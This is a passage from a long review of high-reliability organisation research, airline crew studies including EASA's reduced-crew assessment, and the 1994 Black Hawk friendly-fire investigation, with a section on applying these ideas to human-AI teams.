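The crew also prepares for losing some of its members. Space on board is too tight for spare departments, so the Navy relies mainly on people who can take over other jobs in an emergency. Most officers and many senior sailors know several jobs besides their own. To a lesser extent, the Navy also has units normally work below capacity so that they can take on the tasks of one that fails. The room from which the ship directs combat is a weak point because it is vulnerable and relatively junior officers make crucial decisions there. The ship has no duplicate of this room, but each of the room's tasks has a backup somewhere. For example, a radar aircraft or another ship can direct the fighters, and senior people elsewhere are often "just watching".

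This kind of backup depends on people understanding one another's jobs. Weick, an organisational psychologist who worked with Roberts on the carriers, later described the ideal in a study of the Mann Gulch forest fire as a group in which each member can fill any vacancy and "run a credible version of the role".

### The experts inside the crew

Aircraft carriers have many experts despite high turnover. The chief petty officers, who are senior enlisted specialists, often spend long careers in one trade and move between similar ships. Many officers have also served on other carriers. Rochlin and colleagues thought most officers had time to become proficient at a particular job but not to become true experts, who act on intuition instead of working through a problem. They thought the chiefs and experienced pilots had reached that level.

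The listening described above depends on experienced crew members. A newcomer who has never heard a normal landing cannot tell when one sounds wrong, and a dozen newcomers would do little better. The crew shares the work of noticing problems, but someone first has to teach its members what to look and listen for.

Much of the training on a carrier happens on the job. The researchers described the ship as "one gigantic school" in which all but the most junior people were both teachers and trainees. A typical lieutenant commander was learning one job while training subordinates and preparing for the next posting. New officers questioned established methods and older chiefs defended them, so the crew kept re-examining its procedures. The researchers believed this helped prevent the complacency that can come with a stable routine.

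Constant practice also protects the crew from the loss of skill that Bainbridge described in automated plants. On a busy day, the teams might set the arresting engines by hand 600 to 1,000 times.

Risks rose when crews had less practice. The Navy once shortened a ship's preparation by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise. They succeeded, but the researchers judged that the danger to people and equipment was visibly higher. On a newly built carrier, the first crew could not arrange aircraft on the deck effectively. The planners' model of the deck lay at right angles to the real one, which made it harder to picture where the aircraft would go. These are observations of single ships, but they suggest that the formal structure does not work well until the people in it have enough experience together.

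The carrier studies therefore show that a group can run a machine that none of its members fully understands, but not that the group can do without experts on the machine's parts. They also cannot show whether the crew outperforms one person who understands the whole machine, because no such person was available for comparison.

### Heedful interrelating

Weick and Roberts (1993), in *Collective Mind in Organizations*, tried to explain what members of such a crew do differently. They used the term "collective mind" for a pattern of careful, connected actions, which they called heedful interrelating. People contribute their own actions, understand how those actions connect with everyone else's, and adjust what they do to suit the joint task. A sailor setting an arresting engine, for instance, turns the dial, knows that a pilot's life depends on it, and reports the setting in a way that lets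 others check it.

Weick and Roberts took the idea of heed from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom it meant acting attentively, critically and with purpose. Heed is a matter of degree, and they argued that errors become less common as people relate their actions more heedfully. They also distinguished heed from how long a group has been together, since old teams can become careless and fairly new ones can work with great care. This would help to explain how a carrier copes with constant turnover.

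Weick and Roberts give the example of the bos'n in charge of deck operations, who got up an hour early each day to think about the coming work. According to the Sustainable Minerals Institute's *What do we really know about HROs?* (2021), the bos'n was considering how particular crew members were likely to respond to one another, rather than rehearsing the list of tasks. This is also a form of expertise, though in the crew rather than the machine. Weick and Roberts used the carrier to illustrate their theory, so the example cannot establish that heed caused the low error rate.

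Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, turned the field observations into five general principles:

- Preoccupation with failure: people treat every lapse or near miss as a sign that something may be wrong with the whole system.
- Reluctance to simplify: they keep several interpretations of an event open and double-check one another's conclusions.
- Sensitivity to operations: they maintain a detailed, shared picture of what is happening now.
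- Commitment to resilience: they practise containing problems that nobody predicted, often by forming temporary groups.
- Underspecification of structures: they let decisions move to the people with the relevant knowledge, whatever their rank.

Weick and Sutcliffe later renamed the last principle "deference to expertise". Roberts describes it as a way of switching between two kinds of authority. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine work, but in emergencies and very busy periods they move to whoever knows most about the problem. Part of the group's role is then to find the right expert quickly, which is different from combining everyone's opinions in a vote.

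Deferring to the person with the most expertise works only if people recognise who that is and that person knows enough. Leveson and colleagues point out that front-line workers may lack information about the rest of the system. Operators have sometimes prevented accidents by ignoring unsafe procedures, but they have also caused accidents by ignoring sound ones. People can usually tell these cases apart only in hindsight.

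The first principle also has a drawback, since people must admit their mistakes. Weick and colleagues describe how superiors commended a sailor for reporting a lost tool, even though the report grounded all the ship's aircraft. They also cite research in which better-led hospital nursing units reported more errors, apparently because the nurses felt free to mention them. A low number of reported errors can therefore mean that people are careful or that they are keeping quiet.

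### Checkers who influence one another

In probability theory, a group of checkers is more reliable when its members err independently. The members of a carrier crew listen to the same conversations, learn from the same chiefs and continually correct one another, so their errors should be correlated. Yet the Berkeley researchers credited this closeness with making the ship reliable.

The two accounts are compatible if working together makes each person better at noticing errors. Suppose two checkers who work apart each miss 10% of errors independently, so that both miss 1%. Suppose also that each would miss only 5% if they talked. If a tenth of those misses have a cause common to both checkers and the rest are independent, both now miss about 0.7% of errors, and talking has helped. If half have a common cause, both miss about 2.6%, and the pair would have done better apart. Nobody measured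 individual miss rates or the share of misses with a common cause on a carrier, so we can't tell from the field studies which case applies.

The crew combined both approaches in running the arresting gear, keeping people apart where a shared mistake would be most dangerous and letting them listen to one another elsewhere. The four engine teams worked in separate compartments, so one team's mistake did not affect the others. Rochlin and colleagues noted that all four could go wrong together only if the error came from the tower, where the Navy had added further independent checks.

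Being watched may also discourage social loafing. On a carrier, others constantly watched the people responsible for a task with a critical eye, and the crew regarded this as helpful. But a shared picture of events can mislead everyone who relies on it, as in 1994, when American fighter pilots shot down two American helicopters over Iraq while a radar crew was monitoring the area.

### Normal accidents and *The Limits of Safety*

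Sagan made the sharpest challenge to the Berkeley group in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, which used formerly classified archives to uncover a series of close calls with American nuclear weapons. The weapons programme looked like an HRO from the outside because it had never had an accidental nuclear explosion. Sagan's evidence suggested that this record owed more to luck than outsiders knew.

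A conference abstract by Sagan, *Limits of safety*, gives three reasons why such organisations cannot be as safe as they hope. Extra safety devices in a complex system often bring hidden common-mode failures. Tight coupling lets one failure quickly cause others. People have their own interests to protect, which limits what they learn from accidents and near misses. The last point directly challenges the first HRO principle, because an organisation cannot study failures that its members have reason to hide.

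In a passage quoted in *High reliability organizations* (2019), Sagan wrote that the Berkeley group did not assume people were perfectly rational. Sagan's book nevertheless presented their work as an optimistic theory and Perrow's as a pessimistic rival, and Bourrier credits it with starting the public dispute. La Porte replied in 1994 that the two were not competitors and that the HRO studies could be seen as a continuation of Perrow's work. Perrow did not accept this. *Reconciliation can lead to better application* (Shrivastava, Sonpar and Pazzaglia, 2009) summarises his later position, which was that normal accidents remain inevitable in certain systems whether or not people follow high-reliability practices.

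Probably no record could settle the matter. Leveson and colleagues observe that the near misses Sagan describes can be read as proof of luck or as proof that the defences worked. Accidents can also be inevitable but rare. A very good crew might reduce the accident rate without bringing it to zero, which would be consistent with both theories.

Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents and does not define its concepts clearly. Leveson and colleagues add that it is wrong about which industries are dangerous. Perrow classed aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet airlines have very few accidents. Mining ranked relatively low on the same scale but has historically been very dangerous. Perrow acknowledged that knowing how often accidents happened might have influenced his classification.

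Leveson and colleagues also think the two sides disagreed about redundancy because they had different systems in mind. In the Berkeley cases, backups protected against random failures, such as one person setting a dial wrongly. Perrow was concerned with errors in the design itself, which a second person following the same design will not correct. NASA's Mars Polar Lander had a design error of this kind. Its legs vibrated normally as they unfolded, its software treated the vibration as a landing, as it was instructed to, and the engines shut down while the spacecraft was still in the air. Every part worked as specified, so a duplicate of any part would have done the same.

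### Choosing organisations that had already succeeded

A more basic objection is that the researchers picked organisations with excellent records and then looked for features that might explain those records. Scientists call this selecting on the dependent variable, and Roberts concedes that most HRO research still does it. If organisations that have serious accidents also have constant chatter, backup staff and continual training, those features cannot explain the difference in safety.

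The group says in its defence that it never set out to test such a claim. Bourrier explains that the researchers chose their sites deliberately and wanted to find out how such work was done at all. They declined to make recommendations. Rochlin came to regret the label "high reliability", which implied that the organisations had met a fixed standard, and would have preferred "reliability-seeking". This is a fair defence of the original fieldwork, but it does not justify later managers' treating the findings as a recipe.

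The lack of a comparison group also makes it difficult to tell useful customs from harmless ones. Roberts tells a story, which may not be true, about an army gun crew in which one man always stood to the side with his arm out and his fist clenched. Nobody knew why until a veteran explained that the pose dated from when someone had to hold the horses. Roberts suspects that HROs have similar leftovers that an observer could mistake for safety measures.

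Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. Training and teamwork may have contributed to this decline, but the figures can't show how much, because over a similar period the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, better landing lights and radar control. The figures are totals, so they also depend on how many aircraft the Navy flew.

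The sites were also unusual in their goals and technology. The researchers watched the carriers in peacetime, when the main aim was to train people and bring them back safely, and a captain could cancel flights in bad weather. Leveson and colleagues argue that most organisations cannot put safety first so easily, because they exist to make or sell something. They cite NASA, which gave shuttle staff a screensaver counting down to a construction deadline before the Columbia accident of 2003. They also argue that carriers and air traffic control use stable, well-understood technology, and that controllers deliberately keep aircraft far apart to leave time to correct mistakes. On this view, these organisations were not tightly coupled, although they had been treated as cases where Perrow's theory predicts accidents.

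The description of carriers as stable conflicts with the 1987 account, in which flight operations were the least stable of the three settings. Both can be right, because the people changed constantly while the basic task of catching an aircraft with a cable changed slowly. The task's slow change may matter more to anyone supervising a new machine, because it gave the chiefs time to learn what could go wrong.

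Perrow also accused the researchers of "going native", or getting too close to the people they studied. La Porte had been a Marine Corps attack pilot, and the team depended on the Navy for access. The group placed people from different disciplines around the ship to reduce individual bias, but published little about its methods. The critics' work had a different weakness, because Perrow and Sagan relied mainly on documents written after the event, when it is easier to see which warnings mattered.

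Later research has done little to fill the gap. Bourrier compared four nuclear power stations, and later a fifth, and found that workers often improvised around the rules at some plants but seldom did at others. Bourrier attributed the difference to how each plant was organised. The comparison covered working habits but not accident rates.

There is only weak evidence that other organisations can become safer by adopting the principles. The Sustainable Minerals Institute examined this evidence after a review of mining deaths recommended that mines in Queensland, Australia, adopt them. It cites a search of nearly 1,500 papers that found much about HRO theory, little about applying it and even less about long-term results. A 2019 review by the US Department of Veterans Affairs analysed twenty articles on hospitals and found that hospitals adopting HRO programmes had significantly fewer serious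 safety events. The reviewers still rated the evidence as low in strength because the hospitals had made other changes during the same period.

### Dietterich's proposal for people and AI

In *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich (2018) proposed applying the HRO principles to people and AI systems working together. He reasoned that a human organisation deploys every AI system, so even a reliable program can cause a disaster if the organisation using it is careless. The US Navy had already adopted HRO practices on ships with a partly autonomous defence system after one of them, the cruiser Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner.

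Dietterich's first recommendation is to build the principles into the joint human-AI system. The AI should watch for anomalies and near misses in its own behaviour, in the human team and in the surroundings. It should combine several different models, so that an error in one is less likely to decide the outcome. People should be able to understand and predict its behaviour. It should also model the limits of its own competence and the skills of its human colleagues, so that it can send each problem to the right person. Routing problems this way is an automated form of deference to expertise, and it fails if the AI does not detect that it has a problem.

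The second recommendation is not to use AI where the people around it cannot be highly reliable. Dietterich's example is the South Wales Police, who used face recognition at 15 public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding warrants but raised 2,451 false alarms, so 91.3% of its alarms were wrong. Officers at an event can check each alarm before acting, and Dietterich thought careful procedures could make this reliable. An officer whose body camera flags a face during an armed confrontation has no time for such checks, so the same tool could be dangerous there.

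Third, the AI should monitor the people. Dietterich suggested that it might learn to detect overconfidence, complacency or reduced attention in the team, and should then have the power to halt operations. Even the lowest-ranked sailor on a carrier has the same power. The objection of Leveson and colleagues applies here too, because halting helps only if the system has a safe state to return to. A program that often mistook calm for complacency would also add false alarms.

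Dietterich's paper is a short proposal with no experiment. Most of the work that followed extended the analogy without testing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) recommended learning from both HROs and studies of failure. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) stressed that HROs centralise their goals and culture while leaving many decisions to people on the spot. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) proposed organising groups of AI agents in a similar way.

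The analogy can become very loose. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that gives several AI agents the same task and accepts the answer they agree on, and it presents this consensus as an example of deference to expertise. On a carrier, deference to expertise means that one knowledgeable person can overrule the rest. A consensus system is more like Condorcet's voters, and the majority can outvote the only agent that is right.

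*Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) warns against treating a safety culture as a component that an organisation can install. Culture affects which actions people see as possible and legitimate, but people still have to take them. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) studies failures, including Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and draws a lesson opposite to Dietterich's. It argues that AI developers face the same pressures as the organisations involved in those failures, and could complete every safety procedure and still cause a catastrophe. Its cases have the reverse of the Berkeley group's selection problem, because they were chosen from organisations that had already failed.

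Research on human–AI teams also tends to involve teams very unlike a carrier crew. Many of those catalogued in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?* (2026) consist of one person with one or two AI systems, or two people with one AI system, and most of these were formed only for the task. They are too small to have a dozen people listening, and they have little time to learn what normal operation sounds like.

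## Studies of airline crews, and of flying with one pilot fewer

On an aircraft carrier, many people with different jobs watch over one another. An airliner usually has two pilots with similar training, and either can land it if the other falls ill. Research on airline crews therefore shows what a second expert adds to a first. A recent European study examined what would happen if one of the two slept during part of the flight.

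### How a crew keeps track of its landing speeds

Hutchins (1995), in *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, argued that an airliner's crew and instruments remember and calculate as a single system, rather than this happening in either pilot's mind. Researchers call this approach distributed cognition. An observer in the cockpit can't see inside a pilot's head but can follow information as it passes between cards, dials and spoken words. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist with a commercial pilot's certificate, had watched more than 100 airline flights this way.

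The example is a routine task on the MD-80, a mid-sized jet. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew extends flaps and slats, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing and give it more lift. Each flap and slat setting has a minimum safe speed. Below it, the aircraft comes close to a stall, in which the wing no longer produces enough lift. These speeds depend on the aircraft's weight, so the crew has to find them again on every flight, usually 25 to 30 minutes before landing, when there is little else to do.

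The pilot who is not flying reads the weight from a display and finds the matching card in a booklet, which has one card for every 2,000 pounds or so. For a weight of 121,600 pounds, the pilot uses the 122,000-pound card, which gives 227 knots as the minimum speed before the crew extends anything and 128 knots as the landing speed with the flaps at 40 degrees. The pilot does no arithmetic and cannot match the right weight with the wrong speeds, because each card shows both. In some older cockpits, pilots copied the speeds from a table onto a plastic card and could make mistakes in copying.

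The pilot can still choose the wrong card, so it goes a few inches below the weight display, where both pilots can see it. Either can then compare the weight on the card with the weight on the display at any time.

Next, the first pilot reads the speeds aloud from the card and the flying pilot repeats them. This catches a number that the flying pilot misheard, but not one that the first pilot misread, because the flying pilot would repeat the mistake. To catch a misreading, the flying pilot has to look at the card too.

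Each pilot then slides small markers, called speed bugs, to the right places on the rim of their own airspeed dial. As the aircraft slows, the pilots can see when to change the flaps by comparing the needle with the nearest marker. They don't have to recall any numbers, and an interruption is much less likely to move a marker than to make a pilot forget a speed. If one pilot sets a marker wrongly, the two dials will differ.

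During the descent, the flying pilot calls for each flap setting, and the other pilot should confirm that the speed is right for it before moving the handle. Hutchins thought airlines had probably divided the job this way so that the flying pilot could keep both hands on the controls, and had gained the extra check as a side effect. Before landing, both pilots compare their markers with each other's and with the card. On the final approach, the pilot who is not flying announces any departure of more than 5 knots from the chosen speed. This catches a failure to hold that speed, but not a mistake in choosing it.

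Most of these checks compare copies of one original number. If the weight display is wrong, the card, the spoken numbers and both dials will all give the same wrong speeds. In such a common-mode failure, the best remaining defence is a pilot who knows what the speeds usually are. Hutchins describes pilots judging from experience whether 225 knots seems fast or slow for first extending the flaps.

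Hutchins never saw a crew fail to calculate and set its speeds, but 100 flights are too few to reveal a rare error. His account also simplifies the procedure in an airline's manual. It shows which errors the checks could catch, but not how many they actually catch.

In *Distributed Cognition in an Airline Cockpit*, Hutchins and Tove Klausen applied the same approach to a recording of a three-person crew in a flight simulator. They concluded that expertise lay in the arrangement of the tools as well as in the crew's knowledge and skill. On this view, a designer can move some expertise out of the pilot's head and into the cockpit. The speed markers do this even for a pilot flying alone. But someone first had to work out the speeds on the cards, and the pilot must still know which flap setting each marker stands for, because the dial does not show this.

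Roth, Mavin and Munro (2015), in *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)*, argued that such accounts leave out how cockpits forget. They asked pilots to think aloud and to comment on recordings of their own simulator sessions. Much of the pilots' skill consisted of bodily habits, in which one practised movement leads to the next. These habits became visible when pilots who flew more than one type of aircraft began a sequence from one cockpit in another. Two pilots who came from the same older aircraft may share such a habit, and then neither is well placed to notice it in the other.

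### The European study of reduced crews

If part of a crew's competence lies in its instruments, better instruments might take over part of the second pilot's job. Aircraft manufacturers put this idea to the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), which commissioned a study and published the results in June 2025. A group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre examined whether either of two proposals could be as safe as flying with two pilots. In extended minimum-crew operations, one pilot flies alone during the cruise, the middle part of a flight, while the other rests. In single-pilot operations, one pilot flies from take-off to landing with no other pilot on board.

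Pilots on two-person crews can already take naps of up to 45 minutes in flight. The new proposal would allow rest periods of up to 150 minutes, leaving the other pilot alone for that time. Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared what two pilots would do with what one could do in situations such as a fire, a fuel leak or a sick passenger. They drew on earlier research, interviews with manufacturers, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments.

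Niedermeier and Buch (2025), in *Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies*, put nine crews in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. The captain left the cockpit and the other pilot flew alone until something went wrong. In one scenario, a passenger fell ill, seemed to recover, then had a heart attack, while bad weather closed Lisbon, the most obvious airport for an emergency landing. In the other, one hydraulic system failed, then a second.

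The lone pilots rated their mental workload on a scale of 0 to 10. The median was 3.0 for the sick passenger and 7.9 for the hydraulic failures. Individual ratings for the hydraulic failures ranged from 0 to 10, with two pilots at each extreme.

During the medical emergency, four of the lone pilots called the captain back after the first or second report from the cabin. The other five waited until a doctor asked for an immediate landing. Three of those five changed course before the captain returned, and one headed for Lisbon, overlooking that it was closed. That pilot and the captain found the mistake when they reviewed the decision together.

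Zon and Roelen cite this case as a sign of how vulnerable a pilot is when deciding alone. However, the experiment's records show that a captain in another crew, after returning to the cockpit, also chose Lisbon at first and missed the same notice. The incident is therefore better evidence that a joint review can catch an error than that lone pilots make more errors.

The experiment also tested a rule meant to protect against grogginess after sleep. Returning captains were supposed to watch for 15 minutes without touching anything or joining in decisions. They broke the rule in five of the nine medical emergencies and six of the nine hydraulic failures. None of them had slept, because they spent the rest period in a briefing room or at a coffee bar. A captain who had just woken up might feel the same pressure to help but be less fit to do so.

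None of these runs had both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the experiment cannot show whether a full crew would have done better. Niedermeier and Buch intended only to identify possible problems, and warned that nine crews were too few for statistical analysis. Linda Skitka and colleagues, however, did compare crews with individuals in the laboratory.

The other experiment, in an Airbus A320 simulator, did include a comparison. Crews handled an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a rest period, even though the pilot who had been resting had been awake for less than three minutes. This is the result most favourable to reduced crews, but the sample was small and both pilots were in the cockpit when the fire began. 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Crews also struggled to work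 as a team again after an interrupted rest, which suggests that heedful interrelating takes time to resume.

### Why two pilots are hard to match

The clearest benefit of a second pilot is protection against incapacitation, when illness, sleep or something else leaves a pilot unable to fly properly. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck (2025), in *Report on the Preliminary Safety Risk Identification for SiPOs*, cite American figures from the 1980s. On charter flights and similar services, 32 cases of incapacitation led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. Scheduled airlines had 51 cases, and each time the other pilot brought the aircraft to safety. The comparison probably exaggerates the difference, because the figures come from accident data, which may leave out lone pilots who recovered in time. Even so, the 51 airline cases are direct evidence that having a second pilot works as a safeguard.

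Having a second pilot protects against incapacitation partly because most illnesses strike only one of the two, so their failures are close to independent. The second pilot also notices quickly. In one simulation of subtle incapacitation, colleagues took between 30 seconds and four minutes to detect it, averaging 90 seconds.

Zon and Roelen found no instrument that could do as well. A camera that tracks the eyes may fail if the pilot wears sunglasses or the light is poor. Software that detects strange control inputs has little data during cruise, when a healthy pilot may do nothing for long periods. A flight attendant could check on the pilot every 15 minutes but might arrive too late, and some cargo flights carry no attendants.

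Fatigue makes the solo period riskier, because the pilot has little to do and nobody to talk to. A second pilot does not eliminate the problem. *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, an article on airliners.de, describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' group, in which three out of four European pilots reported microsleeps in the cockpit. Two pilots who have worked the same night are likely to be tired at the same time, so their lapses are not independent.

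A sleeping pilot is also a slow backup, because sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, can last up to 35 minutes. The danger is greatest if the cabin suddenly loses pressure. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds before they can no longer act usefully. A pilot at the controls can reach for an oxygen mask at once, but the resting pilot must first wake up and understand what has happened, so the loss of pressure could disable both pilots.

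The lone pilot also loses a colleague's cross-checks. Someone who has misunderstood a situation is likely to misunderstand it again when checking their own work. Aircraft systems could check some predictable tasks, but the researchers found no substitute for a second pilot's judgement on the rest. The lone pilot would also have to stay strapped in for longer than the two hours or so that healthy pilots average between trips to the toilet.

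### What the study did and did not establish

EASA concluded that, with current cockpits, equal safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated", which is not the same as showing that reduced crews are less safe. The agency requires those who want fewer pilots to prove that safety will not suffer, so missing evidence counts against them. Some of the evidence was missing because the manufacturers had not told the researchers how their planned systems would work. The study therefore gives a lot of detail on what such systems would have to do, but little evidence of how well a finished design would do it.

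The findings also concern the loss of an expert, since a second pilot is trained to do the whole job and can diagnose a failure, question a decision and land the aircraft. The study raised doubts about less qualified substitutes. Zon and Roelen thought a flight attendant could recognise a pilot who had collapsed, but might miss one who was behaving incoherently. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck noted that cabin staff serving as backup pilots would need training and regular practice. The findings therefore support redundancy among experts, but give little support to the idea that several people with partial knowledge could replace an expert.

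A pool of operators on the ground could also supervise flights with a single pilot, with each operator responsible for several aircraft. Roelen and van Droogenbroeck worried about the security and reliability of the radio link, and about how well a bored operator would cope with a sudden emergency. If the only pilot collapsed, the aircraft would also have to choose an airport and land there by itself. They concluded that an aircraft safe enough for one pilot would need to be able to fly with almost no pilot.

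### The smart cockpit and the dispute over crew size

EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that would reduce the crew's workload, monitor the pilots' performance and alertness, detect incapacitation and guard against security threats. The agency wants its benefits demonstrated in ordinary two-pilot flying before it considers smaller crews. This is a cautious way to test a monitor, because a second pilot is there if it fails and can check whether its alarms were right. Two-pilot flights will not show how pilots behave after two hours alone, which would need separate trials.

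Airbus and Dassault have argued that flying the cruise with one pilot would ease pilot shortages and give crews better rest on long flights, according to AVweb's *Proposal Launched For Single-Pilot Airline Ops During Cruise Flight Phase*. Airbus said it was studying the use of one pilot in the cruise but not for whole flights, according to Aviación al Día's *European regulator rules out single pilot flying by 2030* (2023). In a project called DragonFly, Airbus has also tested automatic diversion and landing on an A350, including a simulated case of pilot incapacitation, FlightGlobal reported. Dubois's *Single-Pilot Operations Run Out Of Steam In Europe* suggested that such projects might remain at the research stage for some years without support from regulators.

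The International Transport Workers' Federation, a global group of unions, wants at least two pilots at every stage of every flight. Its *Safety Starts With 2* calls any reduction "cost-cutting sold as innovation". The international pilots' federation IFALPA called the European study "a clear validation" of its concerns, in a statement carried by Aviationline's *Single-pilot concept stalls on safety grounds for now*. The statement also called the study "not a final verdict", which is closer to what the researchers found.

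The study does not settle whether flying with fewer pilots would save money. Zon and Roelen expected no real savings, but they assumed that the legal limits on pilots' flying hours would stay the same. Airlines now add extra pilots on very long flights, and they could save money if two pilots taking turns to sleep were allowed to fly those routes. The subject was delicate enough to affect the project's contact with the public. *Final Report on Stakeholder Engagement* (Ferraiuolo, 2025) records that the researchers consulted manufacturers and pilots' associations, but that EASA asked them to stop promoting their website and chose to keep them out of public events.

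Five months before the study appeared, Goytia (2025) reported in *EASA Delays Reduced-Crew Operations Decision to 2030* that EASA had postponed its decision on reduced crews from 2027 to 2030. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that in September 2026 the agency was working on requirements for AI in particular areas of aviation and developers demonstrated cockpit systems in Cologne.

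The same month, American regulators ended an exemption that for 40 years had let one pilot fly certain Cessna Citation business jets. Comoglio (2026), in *FAA Rescinds Single-Pilot Exemption for Cessna Citation 500*, put the number of aircraft affected at about 1,250. Htin (2026), in *FAA Ends Single-pilot Exemptions for Several Cessna Aircraft*, explained that the change took effect on September 29 and covers models whose certification requires two pilots. The change applies to existing business jets and leaves open whether a future airliner with better monitoring could safely cruise with one pilot awake.

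## Accident and incident investigations

The carrier and cockpit studies mostly followed crews on days when nothing went badly wrong. Accident investigators start with a failure and work backwards. They can often establish who was watching, what each person knew and which checks failed, in more detail than anyone records on an ordinary day.

### Who was watching the Black Hawks

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people aboard. The United States and its allies were protecting Kurdish refugees there, partly by keeping Iraqi aircraft out of a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel. The helicopters carried allied officers, Kurdish representatives and an American political adviser.

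Congress later asked its auditors, the General Accounting Office, to review the Air Force's investigation. GAO's *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997) draws on interviews with more than 160 people and describes several layers of supervision. The fighter pilots had to identify any aircraft before firing. An AWACS radar aircraft with a crew of 19 circled over Turkey. One of its controllers handled aircraft travelling to and from the zone, and another handled those inside it. A senior director supervised the controllers, a surveillance officer oversaw the tracking of unknown aircraft, and a crew commander was in charge of them all. The AWACS also carried a command officer, who reported to a mission director on the ground and could order the fighters to break off an attack.

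The AWACS crew was working together for the first time, and the Air Force had sent experienced staff to help. According to Leveson, Allen and Storey's *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident using a Systems Model*, one of these experts was taking a break in the galley and another had gone to the rest area for a nap.

The table sets out what happened in the air and what the AWACS crew knew.

| Local time | Helicopters and fighters | Radar aircraft |
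|---|---|---|
| 9:21 | The helicopters report that they are entering the zone. | Controllers label them as friendly on their screens. |
| 9:54 | The helicopters leave Zakhu, near the border, for Irbil, deep inside the zone. | The controller who takes the call does not know which city the destination's code name means. |
| 10:12 | The helicopters fly into mountains. | Their signals fade. The surveillance officer sends the senior director an on-screen alert, which disappears after a minute without a response. |
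| 10:20 | The fighters enter the zone, using a different radio frequency from the helicopters. | Nobody mentions the helicopters. A minute later the crew removes their symbol from the screens. |
| 10:22 | The lead pilot reports a low, slow aircraft. | A controller replies that nothing is showing there. |
| 10:25 | The lead pilot reports it again. | A controller now sees something there but does not say that it might be friendly. |
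| 10:28 | The lead pilot reports two Iraqi helicopters. The second pilot reports seeing two. | The fighters and helicopters are too close together on the screens to tell apart. |
| 10:30 | Both pilots fire. | Nobody has told them to stop. |

The AWACS had information that could have prevented the attack. GAO notes that the AWACS began receiving friendly identification signals from the helicopters about seven minutes before the shootdown. The signals were intermittent for three minutes, then continuous for two. The controllers therefore had about five minutes to connect them with the pilots' reports. The signals had stopped by the time the lead pilot identified the helicopters as Iraqi, so the controllers' screens could no longer show that he was wrong.

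### Why nobody stopped the attack

The first safeguard was a rule that fighters must sweep the zone before any other allied aircraft entered it. The helicopters flew to Zakhu so often that commanders had exempted them, but the commanders had not told the fighter pilots. The daily flight order listed the helicopters' flights "as required", without times, because the plans changed from day to day. Almost everyone involved had also told the fighter pilots that there would be no friendly helicopters in the zone.

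The next safeguard was a device on military aircraft that answers a radio query with a code. The helicopters were using the code for flights outside the zone, and the fighters got no answer to their first type of query. A second, more secure type brought a friendly answer for about a second and then nothing. The president of the Air Force's investigating board blamed the wrong code for the first failure. GAO disagreed because a later Air Force analysis found that the fighters should have received an answer on some attempts whatever code the helicopters used. Nobody has fully explained why they did not.

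The pilots then had to look for themselves. The lead pilot looked for three to four seconds, and the second pilot looked for two to three, from further away. The Black Hawks had extra fuel tanks on their sides, which made them resemble the Russian-built Hind helicopters that Iraq flew. Leveson and colleagues point out that the Army had supplied training photographs taken from the ground, which were of little use to a pilot looking down, and that the pictures of Black Hawks did not show these tanks.

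The lead pilot asked the second pilot to confirm the identification. The second pilot answered "tally two", which the leader took as agreement. The second pilot later told investigators that the phrase meant only that there were two helicopters. The check was sequential, so the second pilot had already heard what the answer was supposed to be. The second pilot was a senior squadron officer and an instructor, but that experience could not help much in a two-second look at an unfamiliar helicopter.

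The AWACS crew disagreed about whose job it was to follow the helicopters. When investigators asked who was responsible, the crew commander replied "I honestly don't know" and the senior director said "No one is responsible." The surveillance staff thought their duties ended at the 36th parallel, while the other controllers expected them to identify unknown aircraft everywhere. Air Force regulations made the surveillance staff responsible for unknown aircraft throughout the zone.

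When the pilots reported two Hinds, the command officer began to consider whether Iraq was setting a trap. The officer testified that he or she had no idea the pilots would act so quickly. Written orders required the pilots to report unidentified aircraft to the command officer, who expected them to ask for guidance. They did not, and they fired about two minutes after the identification.

The fighter pilots did not need to hurry. The mission director told GAO that they had time to return to Turkish airspace, refuel and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone. The task force commander thought the pilots rushed partly because two F-16s, flown by a rival group of pilots, were due 10 to 15 minutes later. Stopping the attack over a false alarm would have done little harm. But the attack went ahead unless somebody objected, whereas on an aircraft carrier one sailor's doubt is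 enough to stop a landing.

### Supervisors who relied on one another

Snook, an Army officer and organisational researcher who had survived friendly fire, studied the shootdown in the 2000 book *Friendly Fire*. One of the book's headings is "When Everyone's Responsible No One Is", and Snook called the belief that extra people automatically provide a backup "The Fallacy of Social Redundancy".

The pilots had twice reported an unknown aircraft, and nobody had told them it was friendly, so they had reason to treat the silence as evidence that it was not. Members of the AWACS crew later testified that once the pilots had seen the helicopters and judged them hostile, responsibility passed to the pilots. Each group could therefore take the other's behaviour as a sign that nothing was wrong.

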